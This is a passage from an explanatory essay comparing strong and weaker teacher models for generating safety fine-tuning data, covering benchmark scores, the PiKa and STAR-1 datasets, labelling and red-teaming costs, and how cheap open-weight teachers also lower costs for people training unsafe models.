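An organisation without frontier access can still use a "weaker" teacher that scores well above GPT-4o, the strong teacher or judge in many of the experiments on safety data. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, about 7 points below GPT-5.5 (158.2) and 22 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129.4). It also scored far above the original GPT-4 (126.0), which is roughly the level Lambert thinks a teacher needs. The index doesn't measure how well a model teaches, and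 its estimates are uncertain (the range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3), but a 22-point difference is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

A teacher with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters is much weaker than Kimi K2.6. An organisation might still choose one because it fits on a single machine, its text is closer to the student's own, or it costs less to run for a large corpus. It no longer has to choose one just because the frontier models are closed, since it can use a large open model instead. Large open models need expensive hardware, but companies such as Together and Fireworks rent access to some of them.

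### A small set from a strong teacher

Small datasets are cheap, so a developer could generate fewer examples and spend more on each. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this for general chat in *PiKa*. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of people such as doctors and engineers, and had it write a difficult request suited to each. GPT-4o then wrote several answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best.

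An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model trained on 30,000 PiKa examples scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.5% on Arena-Hard. The same base model trained on 300,000 examples from Magpie-Pro, an earlier synthetic dataset, scored 24.1% and 23.9%. PiKa's answers averaged about 1,300 tokens, so generating the 30,000 final answers would cost $780 at $20 per million tokens. Generating five candidates per request would cost $3,900.

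At the two prices used above, ten times as many tokens from the weaker teacher cost about twice as much as the small set from the stronger one, and training on them takes about ten times as much compute. If the small set is as good, the stronger teacher is the more economical choice.

Part of the gain came from the difficulty of the requests. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify the requests and answer them again, then trained students on 10,000 examples of each kind. Students scored 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with the original requests and 21.9% with the simplest ones. But when Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered the original requests instead, the score fell to 14.6%. Students trained on Magpie-Pro, which has much easier requests answered by the same Llama model, scored slightly higher, at 15.4%. Hard requests therefore seem to help only if the teacher can answer them well.

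This result counts against the weaker teacher, but the comparison has limits. GPT-4o wrote the answers and was also the main judge of the students, so it may have favoured students whose writing resembled its own. The lead over Magpie-Pro persisted with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, though these are also OpenAI models. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, students trained on the two datasets averaged almost the same, 63.5 and 63.2. The better answers may therefore owe more to clearer or more detailed writing than to greater ability.

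Yin and colleagues also removed harmful cases from the data and did not test refusals. *STAR-1*, with only 1,000 records, is more relevant to safety data. Its teacher was an open-weight model, although GPT-4o scored the records. A university could use a current open-weight model for both teaching and scoring. This would give it a strong teacher at low cost, and it would not have to interpret the word "compete" in a provider's terms.

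### Costs that remain

Human judgement still costs far more than generated text. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per preference judgement, having people label 500 pairs to check a small judge model costs $500 to $5,000, or about 8 to 80 times the price of 3 million tokens from a frontier model. Specialists cost more. If a pharmacist earns $100 an hour and takes five minutes to review an answer about dangerous drug combinations, reviewing 3,000 answers would take 250 hours and cost $25,000. A developer can have the specialist read only a sample, but some errors will then remain.

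The cost of evaluation grows with the number of teachers under consideration, because the developer has to train and test a student for each. For two students with attack success rates (ASR) near 20%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.2\times0.8}{n}},$$

where n is the number of test requests per student. To make a difference of 3 percentage points equal to two standard errors, n must be about 1,400. Testing six teachers with three training runs each then requires about 25,000 answers on one benchmark alone. At under a cent each, a judge model can score them for less than $250, but the developer also has to pay for 18 training runs and repeat the tests for over-refusal and utility.

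Fixed benchmarks can't replace red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave in ways its developers did not anticipate. Skilled red-teamers adapt to each answer, and their work takes time even when the training data was cheap. A small company may be tempted to skip red-teaming because the automatic scores already look good.

### Who else benefits from cheap teachers

The same low prices help people who want to train unsafe behaviour into a model. They can also use open-weight teachers and students, and the terms that discourage a university from using a closed model won't deter someone who intends to cause harm. OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks its policies and, where necessary to prevent harm, share information about the abuse. The publisher of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, and can't recall it.

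The remaining costs fall mainly on careful developers. Someone who wants a model to comply with harmful requests has little reason to measure over-refusal, pay specialists to check borderline answers or hire red-teamers. Cheaper generated data therefore cuts that person's costs by a larger proportion than a university's or a hospital's.
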